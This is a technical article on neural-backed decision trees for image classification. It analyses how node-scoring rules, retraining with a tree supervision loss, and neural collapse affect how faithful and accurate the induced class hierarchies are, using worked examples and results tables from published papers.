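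Soft inference also depends on the scale of the logits. If we double all four logits of the first input, the network still picks A and hard inference still ends at C. But soft inference now gives A 27% and C 44%, so its answer changes from A to C. As the scale grows, the more probable branch at each fork gets nearly all the probability, and soft inference approaches hard inference. Two networks that always give the same answer can therefore have soft trees that give different answers, just because one network has larger logits.

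A lopsided tree creates another distortion. Suppose that classes A, B and C have equal logits and the tree separates C from {A, B} at the root. The network gives each class a probability of one third. Both branches have the same average logit, so soft inference gives C one half and A and B one quarter each. The average doesn't depend on how many classes a group contains, so a class behind several forks can get a lower probability than one directly below the root.

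### A scoring rule that matches the network on any tree

Another choice of node score removes all these discrepancies from soft inference. Instead of averaging the logits, exponentiate them, add the results and take the logarithm:

$$S_i = \log \sum_{k \in L(i)} \exp(z_k)$$

Applying softmax to the children of node $i$ undoes the logarithms. Every class below $i$ lies below exactly one of its children, so the denominator covers all the classes below $i$:

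$$p(c \mid i) = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c' \in C(i)} \exp(S_{c'})} = \frac{\sum_{k \in L(c)} \exp(z_k)}{\sum_{k \in L(i)} \exp(z_k)}$$

When we multiply these fractions along a path, the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next. The last numerator and the first denominator remain:

$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

This is the network's own softmax probability. The derivation assumes only that each class has one leaf in the tree, so it holds for any grouping.

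For the first input, the new rule gives {A, B} a score of 5.00 and {C, D} a score of 2.20. The tree takes the first branch with probability 0.943 and then assigns almost all of that probability to A, for a product of 0.942. Regrouping the classes as {A, C} and {B, D} changes the probabilities of the two steps to 0.974 and 0.968, but their product is still 0.942.

Bertinetto and colleagues derive the same identity from the network's class probabilities. They add up the probabilities below each node, then divide each node's total by its parent's to get the probability of stepping from the parent to that node. They also note that a loss that gives every step on the correct path equal weight is the ordinary classification loss. Their method therefore has to weight the steps unequally for the hierarchy to affect training.

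A tree with random groups can therefore match the network's probabilities on every input, as well as its answers, which the earlier example showed. The tree's intermediate probabilities also match the network's. If a random tree gives 97% to a branch containing cat and truck, the network's total probability for those two classes is 97%. This does not show that the network treats cat and truck as a group.

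The same identity appears in economists' models of how people choose between options. According to the tutorial *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, McFadden proposed the nested logit in 1978 to allow for similar options. The logarithm of the summed exponentials, which the tutorial calls the "log-sum" or "inclusive value", enters the formula for a group's value, which can be read as the expected benefit of choosing the best option in the group. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (Pham and Mai, 2026) motivates the model with the example of a new rail connection, which should draw more passengers from other trains than from cars. The ordinary softmax model cannot express this, because adding an option leaves the relative odds of all the others unchanged.

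The nested logit gives each group $g$ a parameter $\lambda_g$ between 0 and 1, and in the notation used here the group's score becomes

$$V_g = \lambda_g \log \sum_{k \in g} \exp(z_k/\lambda_g)$$

The choice within the group also uses the logits divided by $\lambda_g$. Two options with the same logit $z$ have a joint score of $z + 0.69\lambda_g$, so the second option adds less when $\lambda_g$ is smaller. Pham and Mai point out that setting every $\lambda_g$ to one recovers the ordinary model, in which the groups have no effect on the probabilities.

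This makes it possible to test the groups. The tutorial analyses 452 decisions by Japanese firms about where to locate a factory among 57 European regions in nine countries. The nested model, which groups regions by country and has a separate parameter for each country with more than one region, fits significantly better than the ungrouped model. The test works because the groups change the model's predictions. In a tree that reproduces a network's softmax, every parameter is fixed at one, so the grouping doesn't affect the predictions and no data on inputs and outputs could show that one grouping fits better than another.

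### Why a greedy walk can still miss the best class

The new score makes soft inference exact, but not hard inference. Even when the probability of every branch is correct, hard inference can miss the most likely class, because that class may not be in the most likely branch. Suppose the network's probabilities are 40% for A, 0% for B, 35% for C and 25% for D. The {C, D} branch has a total of 60%, so hard inference takes it and returns C, although A is the most likely class.

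Designers of recommendation systems face this problem because scoring every item would take too much computation. In *Learning Tree-based Deep Model for Recommender Systems*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2018) describe an advertising system at the Chinese shopping site Taobao that selects from hundreds of millions of items. They arrange the items as the leaves of a tree and search it level by level. They point out that following the most probable node at each level of a conventional probability tree does not always lead to the most probable leaf.

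In *Learning Optimal Tree Models under Beam Search*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2020) measured the loss in a simulation. They placed 1,000 items in random binary trees, gave each item a random probability of being relevant, and scored each node by the chance that at least one item below it was relevant. Even with exact node scores, a greedy walk ended at an item whose probability was on average 0.059 below the best item's. With scores estimated from 100 examples, the shortfall was 0.095. With exact scores, keeping the 50 best nodes at every level and returning 50 items reduced the average shortfall per item to 0.011.

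Both groups solve the problem by scoring each node by its best leaf instead of by everything below it. Zhu and colleagues' system makes a parent's probability proportional to its best child's. Zhuo and colleagues prove that the search returns the best items on any given tree if each node's score equals its best leaf's probability. For a classifier, the corresponding score is the highest logit among the classes below the node. Hard inference then always ends at the network's top class, as in the random tree described earlier. Both kinds of inference therefore have a scoring rule that guarantees the network's answer on every tree.

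Averaging gives up these guarantees, but it makes the decisions easier to interpret. When a node has two children, the choice between them depends on a single weighted sum of the activation, $(n_1 - n_2) \cdot a$, possibly plus a constant. An analyst can therefore study $n_1 - n_2$ as the direction that separates the two groups. With the logarithm of summed exponentials or the highest logit, the boundary is generally curved or bent, and no single vector describes it. The grouping also matters with averages, since putting a class in the wrong place in the tree can change the answer.

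### Why similar siblings limit the damage

The relation between the two scores shows when averaging is safe. If $\bar z$ is the average logit of a group of $m$ classes, then

$$\log \sum_k \exp(z_k) = \bar z + \log m + \log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_k \exp(z_k - \bar z)\right)$$

The $\log m$ term depends only on the size of the group, so it cancels when sibling groups are the same size. The last term measures how unequal the logits are. It is zero when they are all equal and about half their variance when they differ slightly. For the first input, it is 0.005 for {C, D} and 3.31 for {A, B}, so the average represents {C, D} almost perfectly but greatly understates {A, B}.

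Classes with similar vectors cannot have very different logits. Leaving the constants aside, the difference between two logits is $(w_A - w_B) \cdot a$, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths:

$$|z_A - z_B| \le \|w_A - w_B\| \, \|a\|$$

Clustering groups classes with a small $\|w_A - w_B\|$, which keeps their logits close on every input, even new ones. In the four-class example used to build the tree, the vectors for cat, dog, truck and ship were at 10, 30, 100 and 130 degrees. The cat and dog vectors are 0.35 apart, so with an activation of length 10 their logits differ by at most 3.5. The cat and ship vectors are 1.73 apart, so with the same activation length their logits can differ by up to 17.3.

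An activation of length 10 that points exactly in the cat direction gives logits of 10 for cat, 9.4 for dog, 0 for truck and −5 for ship. In the induced tree, the cat-dog group averages 9.7 and the truck-ship group −2.5, so hard inference follows the correct branch and reaches cat. If we instead pair cat with ship and dog with truck, the averages are 2.5 and 4.7, so hard inference follows the dog-truck branch and returns dog.

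Suppose the network's top class belongs to a group of $m$ classes whose logits are all within $\delta$ of its own. The group's average is then at most $\delta(m-1)/m$ below the top logit, and a rival group's average cannot exceed its own highest logit. Hard inference therefore takes the right branch whenever the top class leads every class in the rival groups by more than $\delta(m-1)/m$. For the first A-to-D input, $\delta$ is 8 and $m$ is 2, so a lead of more than 4 would guarantee the right branch, but A leads C by only 3.4.

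This protection weakens towards the root, where groups are large and mixed. Suppose 100 classes are split into two groups of 50. In the first group, one class has a logit of 15 and the other 49 have 0. In the second group, all 50 have 0.4. The network gives the class with a logit of 15 a probability above 99.99%, but the first group's average logit is only 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the second, so hard inference takes the wrong branch. Soft inference still picks the right class if both groups are split as evenly as possible at each level below, because that class ends with a probability of about 20% and every class in the second group ends with less than 2%.

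With averaged scores, agreement between tree and network is some evidence about the groups, since the cat-ship pairing would often fail, but it is far from conclusive. If one class has a high logit and all the others are equal, the group containing that class has the highest average at every fork of any tree, even a random one. Neural collapse, the tendency of class centres to become equally far apart late in training, pushes networks towards this pattern.

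### Accuracy without retraining

Wan and colleagues measured the effect of replacing the final layer of a trained ResNet18 with an induced tree, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

| Dataset | Classes | Network | Soft inference | Hard inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 57.63% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 45.51% | 39.57% |

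With ten classes, the tree is about half a percentage point less accurate than the network, with little difference between soft and hard inference. With 100 classes, soft inference loses 14 points and hard inference loses 18. With 200 classes, the losses are about 19 and 25 points, so hard inference loses more than a third of the network's accuracy. Retraining recovers nearly all of this loss.

The drop under soft inference comes from averaging logits within these particular groups, and the tree structure alone cannot explain it. With the same trees and logits, scoring each node by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits would make soft inference reproduce the network's softmax, restoring accuracy to 75.92% on CIFAR-100 and 64.13% on TinyImageNet. Similarly, scoring each node by its highest logit would restore the network's accuracy under hard inference.

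Larger groups are a likely reason the loss grows with the number of classes. At the root of a balanced binary tree, a class's own logit makes up a fifth of its group's average when there are ten classes, a fiftieth when there are 100, and a hundredth when there are 200. But the network is also less accurate on the two larger datasets and probably has smaller gaps between its top logits, which would make wrong turns more common even with groups of the same size. Running the tree on subsets of CIFAR-100's classes, using the same trained network, would help separate these effects.

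Soft inference scores higher than hard inference by 0.06 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and 5.9 on TinyImageNet. This fits the worked examples, in which soft inference could sometimes recover from a bad average at the root. But most of the loss remains even with soft inference.

These accuracies limit fidelity but don't measure it directly. Hard inference can agree with the network on at most 75% of TinyImageNet images and 82% of CIFAR-100 images. On CIFAR-10, where the accuracies are almost equal, agreement could be anywhere from 89% to 99%.

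An NBDT and the original network can be equally accurate even when they never agree. For one experiment, Wan and colleagues selected images on which the two gave different answers, so the tree's fidelity to the network on those images was zero. Each model was right on 30% of them.

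## Retraining the network to fit the tree

An induced tree with averaged node scores loses up to 25 points of accuracy when it replaces the final layer of an ordinary network. A different scoring rule would avoid this drop without changing the network, but Wan and colleagues kept the averages and retrained the network. They point out that an ordinary classifier is trained to separate the vectors of individual classes but not those of groups of classes. They therefore added a term to the training loss, called the tree supervision loss, that depends on the tree's predictions.

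### The tree supervision loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. For one image, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class. It is zero at a probability of one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The tree supervision loss applies the same formula to the path probability from soft inference. If $y$ is the right class, $p_y$ its softmax probability and $P(y)$ its path probability, the total loss at epoch $t$ is

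$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\beta_t \log p_y \;-\; \omega_t \log P(y)$$

The tree's weight, $\omega_t$, starts at zero because the tree term slows learning while the class vectors are still close to arbitrary. It then rises linearly as $\beta_t$ falls. The paper's main text gives final tree weights of 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets and 5 for TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but the appendix gives 1 and 10, so it makes sense to try both when repeating the work.

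The four-class example from the discussion of inference shows what the extra term does. The tree separates {A, B} from {C, D}, the logits are 5, −3, 1.6 and 1.4, and the right class is A. The network gives A a probability of 94%, so the ordinary loss is 0.06. The path to A has a probability of 38%, so the tree loss is 0.97, and nearly all of it comes from the root.

To reduce that loss, training has to raise the average logit of A and B relative to that of C and D. Each logit counts for half of its group's average, so at this point gradient descent on the tree term raises the logits of A and B by almost equal amounts, even though the image does not show a B. Suppose B's logit rises from −3 to 3 and the others stay the same. The path probability of A rises to 81%, and the tree loss falls to 0.21. The network's own probability for A falls to 84%, so the ordinary loss triples to 0.18, but the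 total loss still falls.

During retraining with an animal tree, a picture of a cat can therefore raise the dog logit. The ordinary loss never does this, since it lowers the logit of every wrong class. Retraining makes siblings score more alike, as averaging requires, whatever siblings the tree contains.

The tree term has an effect only because the node scores are averages. If the node score were instead the logarithm of summed exponentials, the path probability would equal the softmax probability, and the tree term would only repeat the ordinary loss.

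### A separate loss at each fork

An alternative is to train each fork as its own small classifier, with one cross-entropy term for choosing the correct child. Wan and colleagues call this hierarchical softmax, or the hard tree supervision loss. The method sums the terms only for forks on the path to the correct class, then divides by $N$, the number of inner nodes in the tree.

On paper the two losses are closely related. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

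$$-\log P(y) = \sum_{(i \to c)\ \text{on the path to}\ y} -\log p(c \mid i)$$

For a single image, the path loss is the sum of the losses at the forks along the path, and the per-fork loss is that sum divided by $N$.

Wan and colleagues nevertheless say that the path loss puts more weight on early decisions, which encourages the network to get the broad groups right. One possible reason is that more images pass through the early forks. In a balanced binary tree of eight classes, every image passes through the root, half pass through each fork on the next level, and a quarter pass through each fork at the bottom. Over a balanced dataset, the root therefore accounts for a third of the terms in the path loss and each bottom fork for a twelfth. A per-fork loss weights every fork equally, at a seventh, if it averages over the images that reach each fork and then over the seven forks. If it instead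 adds the terms image by image, the root has the same advantage as under the path loss, and the two losses differ only in overall strength.

*Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (2025) trains neural networks as the tests in a decision tree. At each node, it weights each example by the probability that the example reaches that node. It adds a second factor to balance the two classes, because the data become more imbalanced deeper in the tree.

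Wan and colleagues compared the two losses on ResNet18.

| Dataset | Inference | Path loss | Per-fork loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 94.82% | 93.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 94.50% | 93.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft | 77.09% | 74.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard | 74.29% | 73.23% |
| TinyImageNet | Soft | 63.77% | 61.12% |
| TinyImageNet | Hard | 61.60% | 58.89% |

The path loss does better in every row, including those for hard inference, which the per-fork loss seems designed for. In their code documentation, Wan and colleagues themselves call this odd. (The paper also prints the differences between the two columns, and for CIFAR-100 it gives 1.83 and 0.94 points where the accuracies imply 3.00 and 1.06, so at least one number on each line is wrong.)

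Part of the gap may come from the differing strength of the two losses. Wan and colleagues found that the per-fork loss worked best with ten times the weight of the path loss. A binary tree over CIFAR-10 has nine inner nodes, so a factor of ten roughly cancels the division by $N$. A CIFAR-100 tree has 99 inner nodes, which leaves the per-fork loss about a tenth as strong as the path loss, and a TinyImageNet tree has 199, which leaves it about a twentieth as strong. Differing strength can't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, where the two losses should be almost the same. The cause there must be something outside the formulas, such as how the code averages its terms or ordinary variation between training runs.

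### Accuracy after retraining

Retraining recovers most of the accuracy the tree had lost. On CIFAR-100, it raises the accuracy of soft inference with ResNet18 from 62% to 77.09%, above the original network's 75.92%. For TinyImageNet, the paper contains two figures for the same network and inference method, 64.23% in its main tables and 63.77% in its appendix. The original network scored 64.13%, so the tree is more accurate than the original only if the figure in the main tables is correct.

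The best results on these datasets came from WideResNet28x10, a larger image network.

| Dataset | Original network | Soft inference | Hard inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.62% | 97.55% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.21% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.65% | 67.72% | 64.39% |

On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, an EfficientNet trained with the tree loss reached 76.60% accuracy, compared with 77.23% for the original network. Wan and colleagues took the second figure from EfficientNet's developers rather than measuring it themselves. An earlier version of their paper reported 75.30% for the tree.

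These scores date from 2020 and 2021, and much stronger image classifiers have since appeared, but the small gap between each tree and its own network is still of interest. The lead over older tree methods is harder to interpret. The best earlier ImageNet result in the documentation by Wan and colleagues is 61.29%, from Network of Experts, but that method used networks from before the ResNet era, so some of its 15-point deficit comes from the network rather than the tree. The TinyImageNet comparison is fairer because Wan and colleagues tested an older method, the Deep Neural Decision Forest, with the same ResNet18 as NBDT. It scored 44.56%, about 19 points below NBDT.

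After retraining, hard inference on ResNet18 is still less accurate than soft inference, by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 2.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on TinyImageNet (using the appendix figure for TinyImageNet). Before retraining, the gaps on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were 4.3 and 5.9 points. For WideResNet on TinyImageNet the gap is 3.3 points, but this may mix two sets of models, because the hard scores are identical to those in the earlier documentation while the soft score there was 66.66%, a point lower.

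*From Soft Trees to Hard Trees* examined why trees trained with soft decisions often lose accuracy when they use hard decisions at inference. One reason is that lowering the soft loss need not lower the hard loss, since the two can rank the same trees differently. The soft loss also has many local optima, and the simple fixes in the literature did not fully close the gap. If users will be shown a single path, the reported accuracy should therefore be that of hard inference. On TinyImageNet, soft inference matches the network's accuracy, but hard inference falls three points short.

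Retraining with the extra loss also made the network 0.8 to 2.4 points more accurate when it used its ordinary final layer instead of the tree. A retrained tree should therefore be compared with this retrained network, since the original was trained differently. Even a 0.8-point gain would put WideResNet at about 68.5% on TinyImageNet, above the tree's 67.72%. The tree's improvement over the original network may come from the training, with the tree's decisions adding nothing or slightly reducing accuracy.

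### Later uses of the loss

The closest later test is in *Concept Flow Models*, which trains a tree on path probabilities over a frozen image encoder and describes its objective as similar to NBDT's. One variant drops the named concepts, which makes it roughly an NBDT. It scored 93.73% on UCF-101 (human actions) and 72.14% on CUB-200 (birds), compared with 94.52% and 72.40% for a linear classifier on the same encoder. This supports the claim that a tree trained on path probabilities can come close to a flat classifier, though it is not an exact replication because the forks learn their own weights instead of averaging class vectors.

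*Concept Flow Models* also tried adding a per-fork loss to the path loss, and accuracy fell slightly on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Path loss only | With added per-fork loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 91.13% |
| UCF-101 | 85.44% | 83.78% |
| CUB-200 | 65.79% | 65.38% |

The paper's explanation is that too much supervision at each node disrupts the learning of path probabilities, and it cites Wan and colleagues for the same observation. The evidence for this is thin. In the paper's main comparison, the model without the added loss averaged 91.59%, 84.60% and 65.68% over three runs. Against those averages, the drops are smaller, at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 points, and the runs on CUB-200 had a standard deviation of 0.5. The explanation also has to fit the algebra above. The path loss already contains a term for every fork on the correct path, so apart from a bias that the model learns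 for each class, the added loss mostly counts the same terms again. Still, the results of two comparisons now agree, and neither gives a reason to prefer the per-fork loss.

Path probabilities are also standard in trees that have no connection with class vectors. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) multiplies branch probabilities in the same way, but each leaf holds a learned score for every class, whereas a leaf in NBDT stands for a single class. The model averages these scores, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, before applying softmax and cross-entropy, so its loss does not separate into one term per fork.

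### Which network the tree explains

After retraining, the tree combines groups derived from the old weights with node vectors taken from the new ones, a drawback that the accuracy tables don't show. The code by Wan and colleagues generates the hierarchy from the original network, then uses it unchanged in both the loss and inference.

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network when they could not reproduce its published accuracy, as with WideResNet on the CIFAR datasets. In other experiments, they trained a new network from scratch. A network trained this way takes only the tree from the original network's weights, so its decisions are poor evidence of how the original made its own.

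Wan and colleagues write that their method "forces the model to learn high-level concepts", and they offer some evidence from ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without the tree loss. They looked for the ImageNet photographs whose activations best matched an inner node's vector. With the tree loss, the matches included more kinds of object that the network had never seen in training, which suggests a broader concept of, say, an animal. This is useful for someone who wants a network with such concepts, but it may not show what the original network contained, because a concept that training had to force may not have been there before.

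High accuracy after training doesn't show that the tree groups the classes well. *Concept Flow Models* also trained with trees that grouped the classes at random. On CIFAR-10, the random tree reached 90.82%, against 91.00% for a tree built from weight rows. On CUB-200 the gap was much larger, 60.44% against 66.24%, so bad groups do lower accuracy on a hard dataset. But the encoder was frozen in those experiments, and a network that can change all its layers has more freedom to adapt to a poor tree. Wan and colleagues use a diagram of four classes in a plane to illustrate that a tree pairing distant classes would require the network to move all its points drastically.

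Wan and colleagues defend retraining by arguing that in NBDT the tree itself makes the prediction, unlike methods that justify a network's decisions from outside. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán take the same approach with a different design in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, where convolutional layers extract features and a sparse oblique tree uses them to make the decision. The defence is sound when the retrained tree replaces the original network, provided that the deployed system runs the tree in the same inference mode as the explanation it shows. However, it covers only the last stage, because the path through the tree doesn't show how the earlier layers turned the image into an activation.

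The retrained network's extra accuracy may tempt people to deploy it with its ordinary final layer and show the tree alongside. The tree is then once again used to explain predictions it didn't make. Both answers come from the same logits, so one pass over a test set is enough to measure how often they differ.

A claim about the original network needs more evidence than the retrained model provides. The simplest option is to skip retraining, run the tree on the original weights, and treat the lower agreement as a finding about the tree. An analyst who uses the retrained model should compare its answers with the original's image by image, and should also build a second tree from the new weights and count the groups of classes that appear in both trees. Excluding the root and the single classes, a binary tree over $K$ classes contains $K-2$ groups, which is eight for CIFAR-10.

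Hierarchies built from the original and retrained weights can be compared using existing materials. The NBDT software can build a hierarchy from any saved network, and the project's GitHub *Releases* page offers both sets of weights for some combinations of network and dataset, including ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and WideResNet on TinyImageNet. Wan and colleagues tried rebuilding the tree during training, but the last rebuild came at epoch 120 and their training runs normally lasted 200 epochs, so the experiment does not settle which hierarchy the final weights would produce.

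A group's disappearance from the tree built on the retrained weights would be more informative than its survival. If a group disappears, the retrained model is making decisions with a group that its own weights no longer support. If the group survives, the tree loss may have kept it there, because that loss pulls the scores of siblings together. One could check this by training another network for just as long without the tree term and clustering its weights too. If the group also appears in that tree, the loss did not create it.

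## Checking whether the hierarchy is the network's own

Agglomerative clustering returns a tree for any set of class vectors, so we learn nothing about a network just from getting a tree. The tree's structure depends on the network as well as on the classes. Of the two CIFAR-10 trees described earlier, the one from a WideResNet separates animals from vehicles, while the one from a less accurate ResNet10 groups airplane, cat and frog. Wan and colleagues conclude that a low-accuracy model's tree gives no insight into how a high-accuracy model decides.

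A single tree from each network is not enough to show that either tree reflects a real pattern in the weights. Showing that would require comparing the trees with random ones, repeating the training runs, trying other linkage rules and examining the merge distances, none of which the paper does.

### How often chance produces a sensible group

If every merge joined two groups picked at random, the root would separate the six animals from the four vehicles in 1 tree out of 945. (The root splits the ten classes six to four with probability 2/9, and there are 210 equally likely ways to choose the four.) The top split of the WideResNet tree is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though it comes from a single tree.

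Small groups are much weaker evidence. A given pair of classes, such as cat and dog, will be siblings in about 7% of random trees. About a quarter of random trees will have at least one of four pairs that might seem sensible (cat and dog, deer and horse, automobile and truck, or airplane and ship) as siblings.

A stricter control is to train the same architecture on the same data from a different random seed, cluster the new weights, and count the groups that appear in both trees. Two random trees over ten classes share an average of 0.29 groups out of eight, so three shared groups would be far more than chance predicts. For 100 classes, the average is 0.23 groups out of 98.

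Training ResNet10 again with a second seed could also help interpret its tree, which groups airplane, cat and frog. A given trio of classes forms a group in only 1.4% of random trees, so if these three were grouped again, the group would probably be a real quirk of that design or its training. If they were not, the first tree may reflect noise or something that only one network learned.

Changing the linkage rule takes seconds, since it reuses the same vectors. In the earlier example, frog joined the vehicles under single linkage and the animals under the other rules. A group whose members change with the rule is poorly separated from its neighbours. Agreement between rules is weaker evidence than agreement between seeds, because every rule uses the same weights, including any noise in them.

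### Reading the merge heights

An inner node's merge height is the distance between its two children when the clustering joined them. In the tree over cat, dog, truck and ship, the cat-dog group is well separated because its height, 0.060, is far below its parent's, 1.083. When a group's height is almost equal to its parent's, its members are hardly closer to each other than to the classes outside the group, and slightly different weights could have grouped them differently.

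Under the four classical rules, merge heights never fall from leaves to root, because the procedure always merges the closest groups first. Even random vectors therefore produce a tree with rising heights. The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions is usually within about 0.044 of zero. Among ten random vectors, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.1, so average linkage starts at a height of about 0.90 and ends near 1. Among 100 vectors, it starts at about 0.84. If a network's class vectors produce heights in the same narrow range, the tree has no more structure than one built from random vectors.

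An analyst can get this baseline by clustering random vectors with the same number of dimensions as the real ones, which is how *Concept Flow Models* generates its random trees. It helps to first subtract the mean of all the class vectors from each real one. If the class vectors share a large component, all the cosines are high and all the heights are low, which can make the groups look tight even when the classes are equally far apart.

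Pruning by percentile, as in *Concept Flow Models*, can't detect a flat tree. Some merge heights always fall in the lowest 60%, even when all the heights are nearly identical, so some inner nodes survive whether or not they are meaningful. The paper also suggests pruning a node when a linear classifier can't separate its children. This is a better test of whether a split will work, but in some networks a linear classifier can separate any grouping of the classes.

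### Neural collapse

A network can classify very well and still have flat merge heights. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks had learned to classify virtually every training image correctly, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. During this period, four changes took place together:

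- The activations of each class's training images moved closer to their class average.
- The class averages, after subtraction of their common mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
- The rows of the final layer's weight matrix lined up with those averages.
- The network's answer increasingly matched the class whose average was nearest to the activation, on test images as well.

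The second change determines what happens to a tree. Take $K$ class vectors of length one that sum to zero, with the same cosine $r$ between any two. The squared length of their sum is zero, and it also equals $K$ terms of 1 plus $K(K-1)$ terms of $r$:

$$K + K(K-1)\,r = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two classes is $r = -1/(K-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.01 for 100. The cosine distance is $1 - r = K/(K-1)$ for every pair, so cat is exactly as far from dog as from truck.

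Average linkage takes the mean of these distances, so every merge has a height of $K/(K-1)$. Single and complete linkage give the same value. Ward linkage might seem able to break the tie, since it penalises merging large groups. But the averages of large groups are closer together. For groups of $m_v$ and $m_w$ classes, the squared distance between the averages is

$$\|\mu_v-\mu_w\|^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{m_v+m_w}{m_v m_w}$$

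Ward's method multiplies this by $m_v m_w/(m_v+m_w)$, which cancels the second fraction and leaves $K/(K-1)$ again. All merges therefore tie, so each of the 34,459,425 possible binary trees over ten classes is an equally valid result.

Centroid linkage imposes its own shape on the hierarchy. After the first merge, the average of the merged pair is closer to every remaining class than those classes are to each other. The method therefore adds the remaining classes to this group one at a time, which produces a long chain in which ties decide the order.

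The ties don't depend on the exact value of the cosine. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, analyse a simplified model that treats the last activations as free variables and trains with squared error. When training strongly penalises the final layer's biases, the class averages end up nearly at right angles, with cosines near zero. Subtracting their common mean restores the arrangement that Papyan and colleagues observed. The classes are equally far apart before and after the subtraction, so the merge heights are equal either way. An analyst should therefore check whether the cosines are equal, not only whether they are near $-1/(K-1)$.

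Neural collapse also weakens the control of comparing a tree built from weight rows with one built from class averages. The rows and averages align late in training, so the two trees may agree because they are built from nearly the same vectors, including the same noise.

Papyan and colleagues report that real networks gradually approach this state without reaching exact equality. Small differences in distance remain, and they determine the tree. These differences may be noise or weak traces of real similarity between classes. Merge heights show how large they are, and training with other seeds shows whether they recur. A weak hierarchy could still recur in every training run, in which case it would be a real property of the weights but would make little difference to the network's scores.

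### Every tree classifies collapsed examples correctly

Suppose an activation has collapsed onto its class and points exactly along that class's vector. Let $s$ be the activation's length, and let the class vectors have length one and equal constants. The right class gets a logit of $s$ and every other class gets $-s/(K-1)$. At a fork, the branch that contains the right class and $m-1$ others has an average logit of

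$$\frac{1}{m}\left(s - \frac{(m-1)s}{K-1}\right) = \frac{s(K-m)}{m(K-1)}$$

A rival branch contains only wrong classes, so its average is $-s/(K-1)$ whatever its size. The difference is

$$\frac{s(K-m)}{m(K-1)} + \frac{s}{K-1} = \frac{sK}{m(K-1)}$$

This is always positive. Hard inference takes the right branch at every fork of every tree, even one that puts cat with truck and dog with ship. High accuracy on collapsed examples therefore cannot support one tree over another. (Scoring each node by the logarithm of the summed exponentials goes further and makes soft inference match the network on all inputs, collapsed or not.)

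Soft inference can fail on a lopsided tree when the logits are small. One such tree has four classes and splits off D at the root, then C, and finally separates A from B. With $s = 1$, an example of A gets a path probability of 32% for A and 39% for D, although the network's softmax gives A 56%. Doubling $s$ makes A's path probability higher than D's, and trained networks usually have large logits.

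The difference in score shrinks as the correct group grows, so in a balanced tree it is smallest at the root. But averaging also shortens the node vectors, which makes the scores less sensitive to changes in the activation. A fairer measure of how safe a decision is would be the distance the activation has to move to change which branch is chosen. The table gives both the score difference and this distance for balanced binary trees with $s = 1$.

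| Classes | Score difference at root | Score difference at last fork | Distance to boundary at root | Distance to boundary at last fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.222 | 1.111 | 0.333 | 0.745 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.010 | 0.101 | 0.711 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 1.001 | 0.032 | 0.707 |

With 100 classes, the score difference is 50 times smaller at the root than at the last fork, but the boundary is only seven times closer. That is still a serious weakness, and it could explain why a tree without retraining lost far more accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even if the classes were grouped well.

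A sensible grouping can still help when test images differ from their class average. Suppose a cat image's activation is $1-t$ times the cat vector plus $t$ times the dog vector. If cat and dog are on the same side of the root, the difference in score at the root doesn't change, but if they are on opposite sides of equal size, it is multiplied by $1-2t$, which leaves only a fifth of it when $t = 0.4$.

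A tree can suit a network whose class vectors have no hierarchy, provided that the activations of individual images tend to deviate towards similar classes. The evidence for such a tree would have to come from those activations, especially for images the network misclassifies, because the collapsed weights no longer contain it.

### What happened when researchers trained with random trees

*Concept Flow Models* makes the most direct comparison by including a random tree for each dataset alongside the trees built from weight rows and averaged CLIP embeddings.

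| Dataset | Random | Weight rows | CLIP averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.82% | 91.00% | 92.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.97% | 71.13% | 72.16% |
| UCF-101 | 81.53% | 82.28% | 85.44% |
| CUB-200 | 60.44% | 66.24% | 65.79% |
| TinyImageNet | 60.35% | 70.84% | 71.24% |

The random tree comes last on every dataset, but by very different margins. The tree built from weight rows beats it by 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than ten points on TinyImageNet. The paper gives no spread for these figures. In its main experiment, three runs of the CIFAR-10 model had a standard deviation of 0.38 points, so the 0.18-point difference could easily be chance. The differences of six and ten points on the datasets with 200 classes are too large to be chance, unless the random trees for those datasets happened to be unusually bad.

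In the same paper, a classifier that kept the CLIP-based tree but used random dictionary phrases instead of meaningful concepts scored 64.89% on TinyImageNet, higher than the random tree with meaningful concepts. On CUB-200, the random phrases scored 47.08%, lower than the random tree's 60.44%. Having good groups seems to matter more for the varied objects in TinyImageNet, while telling birds apart in CUB-200 seems to depend more on good concepts.

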